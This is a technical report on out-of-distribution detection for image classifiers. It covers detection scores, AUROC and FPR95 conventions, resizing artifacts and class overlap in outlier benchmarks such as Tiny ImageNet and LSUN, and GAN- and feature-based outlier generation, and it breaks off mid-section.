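# Generated outliers as stand-ins for natural data in out-of-distribution detection

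## Out-of-distribution detection and the three uses of a proxy

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that are unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. For example, a classifier for certain types of skin lesion may be given a photograph of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, when it is used in a clinic, and it will still return one of its labels. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) uses this case to explain why a classifier needs a second output indicating whether the input is familiar enough for the prediction to be useful.

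Developers rarely have the outliers that a detector will encounter in use. Anything outside the training distribution counts as an outlier, so the set of possible OOD inputs is infinite, as Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues point out in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Researchers therefore use a proxy, a data set that stands in for the unknown outliers. Most proxies consist of natural outliers, collected from the world. Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, is a common choice. Other proxies consist of generated outliers, produced by a generative model. Researchers use proxies to train, tune and test detectors, and the requirements for the data differ among these three uses.

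### Known classes, new classes and changed appearances

CIFAR-10 is a convenient running example. It contains 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For a classifier trained on it, new photographs of these ten classes are in-distribution (ID) data. A photograph of an apple or a mountain is out-of-distribution (OOD) because none of the ten labels is correct for it.

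Formal definitions of OOD are rare. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found none in earlier work and proposed their own in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that compares some 40 detection methods. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD relative to the ID distribution if, for every δ between 0 and 1 and every ε above 0, some region holds more than δ of the OOD probability and less than ε of the ID probability. This means that almost all of the OOD data lies where ID data practically never occurs.

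In practice, benchmarks use class to decide whether an image is OOD. A semantic shift changes what an image depicts, for instance an apple instead of a dog. A covariate shift changes how the image looks or how it was recorded, such as blur, a drawn style or a different camera. Only a semantic shift makes an image OOD, so the classifier should still label a blurry dog as a dog.

Whether a generated picture of a known class counts as OOD depends on the detector's job. Suppose an image generator produces a convincing horse. In *MiraGe*, Shi, Lu and colleagues (2025) build a detector of AI-generated images, which has to separate natural images from generated ones whatever they depict, so it should flag the horse. A detector of new classes should let the horse through, because "horse" is one of the ten labels and the picture has undergone a covariate shift at most. (Under a literal reading of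 the formal definition, generated horses would be OOD if the generator left a trace that no photograph carries, because they would occupy a region without ID data. Going by class avoids this problem.) The distinction matters when someone trains a detector with photographs as ID data and generated pictures as outliers. Both jobs then require flagging the same pictures, so a detector meant to find new classes can do well on such data by learning to recognise generated images instead.

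Outliers also differ in difficulty. Near-OOD data closely resembles the ID data, and far-OOD data plainly does not. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues place Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (a sister collection with 100 other classes) in the near group, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes in the far group. The line between the groups is partly a matter of convention:

- In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD sets have only a semantic shift, and far-OOD sets have an obvious covariate shift as well.
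- For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are too diverse for a division by meaning, Zhang and colleagues sorted the outlier sets by how well existing detectors performed on them.
- Mukhoti and colleagues object that nobody has a measure of nearness that is independent of a model. They use two kinds of similarity instead. Near-OOD images look like the ID data but depict something else, far-OOD images differ on both counts, and "shifted" images depict a known class but look different.

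The last scheme is probably the most useful for generated outliers, because researchers can include both similarities in a generator's training loss, as Mukhoti and colleagues did.

Existing detectors do not distinguish the two kinds of shift very well. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected ImageNet pictures to the ID test data, so a good detector would have to accept them. On near-OOD data, most methods then lost more than 10% in AUROC, the measure of separation explained below. Even the method with the smallest loss fell from 72.85% to 66.17%. Detection scores evidently depend on how an image looks as well as what it depicts, which is why the traces left by a generator are a concern.

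### Detection scores

Most detectors are small additions to a trained classifier. They compute a detection score $s(x)$ for each input $x$ and flag the input as OOD when $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. In this report, a higher score means the input is more likely to be OOD; many papers use the opposite sign.

A classifier with $K$ classes first produces $K$ real numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

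$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), with a minus sign so that an unsure prediction gets a high score:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_c\, p_c(x)$$

This score has a known weakness: networks can give very high probabilities to inputs far from their training data. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed to work with the logits directly:

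$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{f_c(x)/T}$$

When the constant temperature $T$ is 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the energy plus the largest logit. On ID images the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so the two terms partly cancel, and the softmax loses information that the energy retains. For example, adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. In one pair of images, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from the SVHN data set had nearly the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

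Other scores look one step earlier in the network, at the feature vector $h(x)$ from which the last layer computes the logits. One of them, which *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) includes in its overview of the field, is the distance from $h(x)$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the feature vectors of the training images:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert h(x) - h_{(k)}(x) \rVert_2$$

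Here $h_{(k)}(x)$ is that neighbour. The Mahalanobis distance, an older related method, models the training features as a mixture of Gaussians and accounts for their spread.

No detection score is best on every benchmark. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.64% for the nearest-neighbour distance, 88.03% for MSP and 87.58% for energy. On the near-OOD sets for ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour distance had the lowest AUROC of the three, at 71.10%, compared with 76.02% for MSP and 75.89% for energy. A finding about generated outliers based on one score may therefore not hold for the others.

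### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose that a detector gives the following scores to ten images. The numbers are invented.

| Images | Detection scores |
|---|---|
| Five CIFAR-10 test images (ID) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Five images of other classes (OOD) | 0.15, 0.65, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random ID image. Here there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The outlier with score 0.15 scores higher than two of the ID images, and each of the other four outliers scores higher than all five. That makes 2 + 20 = 22 pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 88%. Ties count half, but there are none here. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%.

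FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures performance at one threshold. In most recent papers it is the share of OOD examples that the detector accepts as ID when it accepts 95% of the ID examples. With five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to lie just above 0.60. The detector then also accepts one of the five outliers, the one with score 0.15, so FPR95 is 20%.

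"Positive" has no agreed meaning. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats the outliers as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID examples that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the outliers. Under this definition, the detector in the invented example must flag every image scoring 0.15 or higher to catch all five outliers. It then also flags the ID images with scores 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, so FPR95 is 60%, three times the earlier figure for the same detector and scores.

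Later papers usually reverse the 2018 convention and take ID data as positive. Liu and colleagues do this, the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes the metric this way, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses the reversed convention. Exceptions include *OpenOOD v1.5*. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) avoids the confusion by renaming the 2018 quantity FNR@95. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers never define their positive class.

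This can easily mislead anyone who compares published tables. For the MSP score on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 34.9%, and Liu and colleagues report 51.0%. The averages cover different outlier sets, but they also measure different errors, and converting one to the other requires the underlying scores. AUROC does not have this problem because it depends only on the pairwise comparisons.

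The two metrics can also disagree about which score is better. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Liu and colleagues, replacing MSP with energy improved FPR95 on a set of texture photographs from 59.28% to 52.79% but lowered AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%. Energy mistook fewer outliers for in-distribution data at the single threshold FPR95 uses, but separated the two groups less well over all thresholds taken together.

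### Outlier exposure and shortcuts

All three scores above work on a classifier that has never met an outlier. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, changes the classifier itself. It trains the network on its normal task and, at the same time, on a set of auxiliary outliers for which it should give no class a preference. For a classifier with softmax outputs $p(x)$ the objective is

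$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \log p_c(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is small when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability. The second term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction on an outlier. With ten classes, the second term is smallest, at log 10 ≈ 2.30, when every class gets 10%, and rises to about 4.15 when one class gets 91% and the others 1% each. The weight λ sets the balance between the terms; Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

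This works well with natural auxiliary data. The outliers for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removal of the images that also appear in the CIFAR sets. Ten passes of fine-tuning raised the average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8%, while the classification error rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%.

But the objective does not specify how the network should recognise an outlier, so any cue that separates the two training sets will lower the loss. A shortcut is an easy cue that lets a detector succeed on the data at hand without recognising unfamiliar content. It is often an artifact, meaning a trace of generation, resizing or compression that is unrelated to what the example depicts.

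When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as auxiliary outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers. In their text experiments, detection improved significantly once they had processed the auxiliary sentences to resemble the ID text more closely. They reason that, without this step, the network may find easy cues that satisfy the objective in an unintended way. The trace a generator leaves in its images could be such a cue. If every outlier comes from one generator and every ID image from a camera, a network that detects only that trace gets a low loss but may still be useless for detecting natural outliers, such as a photograph of an apple.

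Shortcuts are just as harmful in test data, where they inflate the result instead of making the detector worse. Zhang and colleagues left two older, resized test sets out of their benchmark because obvious artifacts made the outliers trivial to detect.

### What "good" means for each use

**Training outliers** are good if they improve the detection of natural outliers that were absent from the detector's training data. How well the detector separates the training outliers is not evidence of this, as the noise experiment shows. The test outliers must also belong to different classes from the training outliers. In the first version of OpenOOD, the two sets of classes overlapped, which, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

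Even natural training outliers pass this test only in part. With the overlap removed, Zhang and colleagues compared outlier exposure with plain MSP. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC from 80.27% to 88.30%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it raised near-OOD AUROC from 83.34% to 84.84% but lowered far-OOD AUROC from 90.13% to 89.02%. They conclude that auxiliary outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. A generated training set should therefore be tested on both near and far natural outliers and, for a fair comparison, measured against both a natural training set and no outliers.

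**Validation.** Validation outliers are used to choose settings, such as λ in outlier exposure or $k$ in the nearest-neighbour distance, and sometimes the threshold. They are good if they lead to the same choices as natural outliers would. This is a fairly mild demand for settings, because a validation set that makes every AUROC ten points too high is still fine if it ranks the best setting first.

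A threshold is more delicate because it depends on where the scores lie. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that developers should fix one threshold for all test sets, using either ID data alone or separate validation outliers, since a deployed system cannot adjust its threshold to outliers it does not know. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, ODIN, a softmax-based detector, missed 50.92% of the SVHN house numbers when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the ID images. When they set the threshold using CIFAR-100 as validation data instead, ODIN missed only 17.00% of the house numbers but also flagged 19.56% of the ID images. Easier or harder validation outliers would have changed the balance between these two errors.

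**Testing.** Test outliers are good if they give the same result as natural data, either in level or in ranking. Someone deciding whether a detector is safe enough to deploy needs the level to match, so an AUROC of 95% on the proxy should mean roughly 95% on natural outliers. Someone choosing between detectors needs only the ranking to match. Mukhoti and colleagues defend their generated test sets on the basis of ranking. Detectors mostly scored lower on them than on the usual natural sets, but the order of the detectors was broadly the same. Shortcuts raise the level, and they may also change the ranking if some scores respond to an artifact more strongly than others.

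Even a natural dataset can do one of these jobs well and another badly. CIFAR-10 is a standard near-OOD test set for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that using it as a source of training outliers for the same classifiers hardly improved on the baseline. They suspect that it lacks diversity. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-100 training outliers, increasing the number of outlier classes from ten to thirty raised the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of separation, from 78.5% to 85.1%, and further classes added very little.

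Artificial outliers show a similar split. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ with validation outliers that included pure noise and ID images that had been speckled with noise, cut into 16 patches and shuffled, or inverted in colour. Models trained with this value made large gains on natural test sets. Crude artificial outliers were evidently enough to find a workable λ, though perhaps not the best one. In the same study, noisy images had failed as training outliers.

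## Choosing and cleaning the natural comparison set

To judge whether generated outliers can replace natural ones, a developer has to compare the two, and faults in the natural set distort the comparison. Two faults are common, and some sets have both. Resizing can leave artifacts that make the outliers too easy to detect, and images of known classes can end up among the outliers, which makes a good detector look worse than it is. Because the first fault raises detection scores and the second lowers them, a generated set may match a faulty natural set by accident and still be a poor replacement for clean natural outliers.

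### Tiny ImageNet and its 32×32 versions

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes taken from ImageNet, and its images measure 64×64 pixels. Using them as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier requires reducing them to 32×32. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) did this in two ways with the 10,000 test images in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced ODIN. For "TinyImageNet (crop)" they cropped a random 32×32 patch from each image, and for "TinyImageNet (resize)" they shrank the whole image. They made the same two versions of LSUN, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of scene.

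A patch keeps the original pixels but covers only a quarter of a Tiny ImageNet picture, so it may show an ear and some grass instead of a dog. A resized picture shows the whole dog, but its pixels are computed by the resizing program. Liang and colleagues also measured how far each set is from CIFAR-100, using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two sets of images. The patches tended to be farther away, which they suggest is probably because a patch contains only local detail.

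The resized sets became popular benchmarks. On Tiny ImageNet, with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR95 from MSP's 34.7% to 4.3% on the patches, and from 40.8% to 7.5% on the resized images. It isn't possible to tell from these numbers alone how much of ODIN's success came from recognising unfamiliar content and how much came from the way the images had been prepared.

### A detector that measures only smoothness

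Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, noticed artificial noise in the resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN and blamed a broken resizing operation. To find out how much the noise alone gives away, they built a detection score directly from pixel values, without any neural network. It starts from the total variation of an image $x$, which is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

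$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{N}} \lVert x^{(i)} - x^{(j)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbouring pairs. For example, the following two grids contain the same nine (invented) brightness values in a different order:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 2 \\ 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

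Each grid has six horizontal and six vertical pairs. In $A$, every horizontal pair differs by 1 and every vertical pair by 0, so the total variation is 6. In $B$, two pairs in each direction differ by 2 and four differ by 1, which gives 2 × (2 × 4 + 4 × 1) = 24.

The smoothness score is the distance between an image's total variation and the average over the $M$ training images:

$$s_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \Big| \mathrm{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{TV}(x_m) \Big|$$

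If the training average were 8, grid $A$ would score 2 and grid $B$ would score 16. A uniform grid has a total variation of 0 and would score 8, so the score rises for unusually smooth images as well as for grainy ones.

Tack and colleagues then made repaired versions of both sets with a different resizing function, from PyTorch's torchvision library. The table gives AUROCs for the smoothness score and for three detectors that do use a neural network, with CIFAR-10 as ID data.

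| Detector | LSUN, resized | LSUN, repaired | ImageNet, resized | ImageNet, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 95.70% | 44.13% | 90.53% | 52.76% |
| MSP of an ordinary classifier | 90.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| Network trained to predict rotations | 89.2% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| CSI, trained without labels | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |

On both older sets, the smoothness score, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic on pixels, separated the outliers better than MSP did with a trained classifier. On the repaired sets, it was close to useless. It scored 44.13% on LSUN, slightly below chance, so the repaired LSUN images tend to be nearer to the CIFAR-10 average than CIFAR-10's own test images are. It scored 52.14% on CIFAR-100, which is a useful reference because CIFAR-100 images look much like CIFAR-10's and differ mainly in class.

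The artifacts also changed the ranking of the detectors. The rotation network beat MSP by 2.2 points on the old ImageNet set but trailed it by 4.2 points on the repaired set, which has more realistic images.

A high smoothness AUROC is a warning but doesn't prove that a set contains artifacts. The score reached 85.88% on the SVHN house numbers, which never went through the faulty resizing, probably because close-up digits contain less detail than photographs of animals and vehicles. The score also reached 66.17% on blends of two CIFAR-10 images, where averaging would be expected to smooth the pixels.

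The fall from 90.53% to 52.76% reflects new content as well as a new resizing method, because the repaired ImageNet set doesn't contain the same pictures as the old one. The old set covers the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, whereas the repaired set covers 26 of the 30 classes in ImageNet-30, leaving out four that overlap with CIFAR-10 (airliner, ambulance, parking meter and schooner). The LSUN comparison is a little cleaner, since both versions cover ten scene classes, but the repaired version uses training photographs and the old one uses test photographs.

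### The same photographs with four interpolation methods

In *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022) removed this confusion by shrinking the same 10,000 LSUN test images with each of four interpolation methods in Pillow, a Python image library.

Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies one old pixel for each new one and discards the rest. When it shrinks a picture from 256×256 to 32×32 pixels, it keeps one pixel in 64. In a photograph of a lawn, two neighbouring pixels in the result may come from unrelated blades of grass and differ sharply, an error called aliasing. Pillow's bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos methods remove most of the aliasing by computing each new pixel as a weighted average over an area of the old picture.

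The table gives the FPR95 of four detectors on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. Lower is better.

| Detector | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 41.5% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.3% |
| Energy | 28.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Gram matrices | 1.8% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| AMP (their own method) | 7.1% | 13.0% | 13.9% | 14.3% |

The Gram-matrix detector compares correlations between features inside the network with those of the training data. It was almost perfect on nearest-neighbour images, with an AUROC of 99.2%, but the worst of the four on bicubic images, with 90.6%. These correlations describe texture well, which is presumably why the detector reacts so strongly to aliasing. MSP, which uses only the final probabilities, changed by 4 points in FPR95. Since the photographs and the classifier stayed the same, only resizing can explain these differences.

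On CIFAR-100, the other scores were affected more. FPR95 for energy rose from 52.4% with nearest-neighbour images to 83.3% with bicubic ones, and its lead over MSP shrank from almost 17 points to less than one. The three averaging methods gave results within about 4 points of each other in every case. The experiment covers only one outlier collection and one network architecture, so the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to Tiny ImageNet, but their direction agrees with the results for the repaired sets.

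Interpolation methods with the same name can work differently in different libraries. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, report that earlier papers often used linear interpolation, and that this caused severe aliasing and made the outliers easy to detect. Yet Pillow's bilinear images behaved much like its bicubic ones. The most likely reason is that some libraries use only the nearest few pixels however much they shrink the image, while Pillow uses a wider area the more it shrinks the image. Anirudh and Thiagarajan cite a 2021 study by Parmar and colleagues, which examined resizing in several common libraries and found Pillow's bicubic method the most reliable.

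When Wang and colleagues used Lanczos interpolation for all their images, ODIN's advantage over MSP on Tiny ImageNet largely disappeared. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, ODIN had an AUROC of 86.35% against 85.66% for MSP on VGG-16, and 85.46% against 86.53% on ResNet-34. On the resized set of Liang and colleagues, ODIN had reached 98.5% and MSP 94.1% with a DenseNet. Aliasing probably doesn't explain the whole change, because the networks differ and Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on 1,000 held-out images from each outlier set.

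### Known classes among the outliers

Correct resizing does not remove images that belong to a known class. Tiny ImageNet includes golden retrievers, tabby cats, bullfrogs and sports cars, and CIFAR-10 has classes for dogs, cats, frogs and automobiles. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the overlap includes lions and mushrooms. If a detector accepts a Tiny ImageNet tabby as a cat, the benchmark counts this as an error even though the classifier has a correct label for the image.

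A simple calculation gives an idea of the damage. Suppose that a share $c$ of the supposed outliers are really ordinary ID images. At the FPR95 threshold the detector accepts 95% of them, so that

$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,\text{FPR95}_{\text{true}} + 0.95\,c$$

If 10% of the images in the OOD set are ID, a true FPR95 of 10% rises to 18.5%. A true AUROC of 95% falls to 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%, because the expected AUROC for comparing ID images with other ID images is 50%.

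Researchers have dealt with the overlap for CIFAR in two ways. Yang and colleagues (2021) built SC-OOD, a benchmark for "semantically coherent" OOD detection. According to Anirudh and Thiagarajan, it moves outlier images with familiar content into the ID set and removes resizing artifacts, so that content should be the only remaining difference. A detector then has to accept a Tiny ImageNet tabby even though it comes from a different collection. OpenOOD leaves the overlapping images out of the outlier set. SC-OOD is the stricter test because a detector that recognises collections instead of classes will also wrongly reject ID images that come from another collection.

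Energy averaged 83.83% AUROC on SC-OOD with CIFAR-10 as ID data, compared with 91.88% on six conventional sets. The two averages come from different networks and outlier sets, so cleaning accounts for only part of the gap, perhaps a small part.

The problem is larger for ImageNet classifiers because almost any photograph may contain an object from one of their 1,000 known classes. In their 2023 paper introducing NINCO, a hand-checked outlier set, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein drew 400 images from each of eleven popular outlier sets and removed every image that contained an object from a known class. They kept 2,715 of the 4,400 images, or 62%.

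In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) used the remaining images to compare the full sets with the cleaned samples. They tested 21 detection scores on EVA02-L, a large image classifier, and reported the best one for each set. The table shows seven of the eleven sets.

| Outlier set | Survivors out of 400 | Best FPR95, full set | Best FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
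| Species | 172 | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB easy (classes from a larger ImageNet) | 151 | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Places (scenes) | 153 | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Textures | 288 | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 309 | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 368 | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 383 | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Across all eleven sets, the average fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. SSB easy appeared much harder than ImageNet-O before cleaning but was easier afterwards. A developer who matched the difficulty of generated outliers to the full SSB easy set would have been matching it to largely mislabelled images.

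These figures are less precise than they look because the cleaned samples are small. For example, 7.3% of the SSB easy survivors is just 11 images. Choosing the best of 21 scores separately for each sample also favours scores that did well by chance, and chance has a larger effect in small samples. A drop of 20 points is far too large for these effects to explain, but the 0.7-point difference for plants could easily be noise.

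The formula above also overstates the effect here. For Places, with 62% of the images removed and a cleaned FPR95 of 9.2%, it predicts an FPR95 of about 62% for the full set, but the measured value was 25.3%. This is probably because many of the removed images are not ordinary ID images. A photograph of a street may contain a known object in the background and still look unfamiliar to the classifier. Whether such a photograph should count as OOD depends on the definition, and the NINCO audit used a strict one that excludes it.

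The ID data can be contaminated with outliers, too. Rozumnyi and colleagues searched the ImageNet validation set for images that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". They started from 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had left without a class. Two annotators judged each image independently, using a language model's description, reverse image search and pictures of similar classes. A third joined them to settle disagreements. They confirmed 655 images as OOD, found a known class in 962, and could not settle the remaining 980.

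The 655 images form Fi-ImageNet-1k, which is much harder than the other natural sets. The best FPR95 with EVA02-L is 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. Some of this difficulty comes from selection, because the original annotators had already mistaken these images for known classes. But the set is less likely to introduce artifacts, because its images went through the same collection process as the ID images. NINCO and similar sets take their images from elsewhere, and Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that detectors could exploit the resulting difference in appearance.

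### Versions in use and how to check them

Several versions of the CIFAR outlier sets have been in use for years, so a table that says only "Tiny ImageNet" or "LSUN" could refer to any of them. Cho, Seol and Lee (2021), in *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection*, had already switched to the repaired LSUN and ImageNet sets, while Anirudh and Thiagarajan still included the old resized ones in their main comparisons a year later. Version 1.5 of OpenOOD excludes the old resized sets and uses the filtered Tiny ImageNet, so it is a sensible starting point for CIFAR detectors.

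For ImageNet detectors, Rozumnyi and colleagues list SSB, NINCO, iNaturalist and Textures among the sets in OpenOOD. NINCO (5,879 images) and ImageNet-OOD (31,802 images) are the safer choices because their makers checked every image for known classes. Fi-ImageNet-1k is a useful addition for very difficult outliers, but it has only 655 images, so its FPR95 has a margin of error of up to 3.9 points.

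It makes sense to check any comparison set in the following order, since a problem with its source or resizing may mean starting again from different files.

1. **Source.** Find the original images and note which split and which classes the set contains. Check also whether any detector in the comparison has trained on the same collection. On SC-OOD, for example, outlier exposure used Tiny ImageNet for training, and Tiny ImageNet is also one of the test sets.

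2. **Resize code.** Start from the full-size files where possible, because nobody can remove aliasing reliably afterwards. Use one function for all outlier sets, natural and generated, and record the library, its version and the interpolation method. Then compute the smoothness score against the ID data. If it gives an AUROC far from 50%, look at the images to see whether content or processing is responsible.

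3. **File format.** JPEG compresses a picture in blocks of 8×8 pixels and can leave faint edges between them. Tiny ImageNet comes as JPEG files, while CIFAR-10 comes as plain arrays of pixel values. A 32×32 patch from a Tiny ImageNet picture keeps the blocks at full size, and halving the picture shrinks them to 4×4. Saving the ID images and all outliers in the same format at the same stage avoids adding a new difference, though it won't erase traces of earlier compression.

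4. **Class overlap.** Compare the class lists by meaning, since a search for identical names would miss that a Labrador retriever is a dog. Remove the overlapping classes, or move them to the ID side if the detector should also accept known classes from a new source.

5. **Manual sample.** Look at a random sample from what remains, because class lists don't mention objects in the background. With 400 images, as in the NINCO audit, an estimated contamination of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 points. Decide beforehand how to treat unclear images. The annotators of Fi-ImageNet-1k could not agree on a verdict, or could not reach one, for 38% of their candidates, even with several sources of evidence for each image.

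## Generating outliers from a model

A developer who has a clean natural set still needs generated outliers to compare with it. Some methods generate images, while others generate only feature vectors for a classifier's last layer. Both kinds have to estimate where the ID data ends, usually without any examples from beyond that boundary. The methods differ mainly in how they make this estimate.

### A GAN trained together with the classifier

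A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image comes from the training data. As the generator gets better at fooling the discriminator, its images come to resemble the ID data. A perfect GAN for CIFAR-10 would produce only images of the ten known classes, so it could not supply outliers.

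*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) added a term that keeps the generator near the edge of the ID data. A two-dimensional experiment in the paper shows why this helps. A classifier learned to separate two clusters of points and to be unsure on 100 outliers. When the outliers came from a square 100 units wide, the classifier stayed overconfident around the clusters. Drawing them from a square 40 units wide made it confident on the clusters and unsure everywhere else, even in the parts of the large square that contained no outliers. The smaller square has 16% of the area, so the same 100 points cover the surroundings of the clusters about six times as densely. Images have thousands of dimensions, so covering that space evenly would take an impossible number of outliers.

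The joint objective trains the classifier, with parameters $\theta$, at the same time as the GAN:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]}_{\text{classification}} + \beta\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x))\big]}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]}_{\text{GAN loss}}$$

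The uncertainty term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the classifier's prediction. It equals the outlier term of outlier exposure minus the constant $\log K$, so it is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability.

The generator affects both the uncertainty term and the GAN loss, which pull it in opposite directions. The invented numbers below, with β = 1, show the result for three possible images from a CIFAR-10 generator. Training the generator lowers the sum in the last column.

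| Generated image | $D(x)$ | $\log(1-D(x))$ | Divergence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing horse | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1.85 | 1.16 |
| Blurred shape of no clear class | 0.40 | −0.51 | 0.10 | −0.41 |
| Coloured noise | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The discriminator classifies the horse as real, but the classifier gives it 91% for one class, so the divergence is large. For the noise, the classifier gives no class a high probability, but the discriminator easily identifies the image as generated. The blurred shape has the lowest sum because both terms are fairly low, and images like it lie near the edge of the ID data.

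Each round of training updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier, which uses newly generated images as its outliers. Lee and colleagues state that the procedure must converge because it steadily lowers the objective. But the discriminator's update raises the objective, so this argument is incomplete at best.

The method uses the classifier's uncertainty as a stand-in for low density, but the two can differ. A picture halfway between a horse and a deer may be rare in the ID data, but if the classifier gives 45% each to horse and deer and 1.25% to each of the other classes, the divergence is still 1.36. The generator will tend not to produce such pictures until the classifier has learned to spread its prediction over all ten classes. A classifier can also assign very high confidence to an input far from its training data, as noted earlier for the MSP score.

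Tests of where the generated samples fall gave mixed results. For a mixture of two Gaussians, Lee and colleagues found the samples around the boundary of the distribution, but the classifier in that test had already trained on outliers from the surrounding area. On handwritten digits, their GAN still produced some new digit-like images. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) repeated the test on low-dimensional toy data. The samples came close to the boundary but covered only part of it, which leaves the classifier without outliers in the remaining directions.

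### Sampling in feature space

GANs are difficult to train, especially when they must produce whole images. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), short for virtual outlier synthesis, avoids the problem by generating points in the classifier's own feature space, which has far fewer dimensions than the images. It is designed mainly for object detection, where each object in a picture has its own feature vector, but it works the same way for whole-image classification.

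VOS assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. During training, it keeps a queue of recent feature vectors $h(x)$ for every class and computes a mean for each class $k$, along with one covariance matrix for all classes together:

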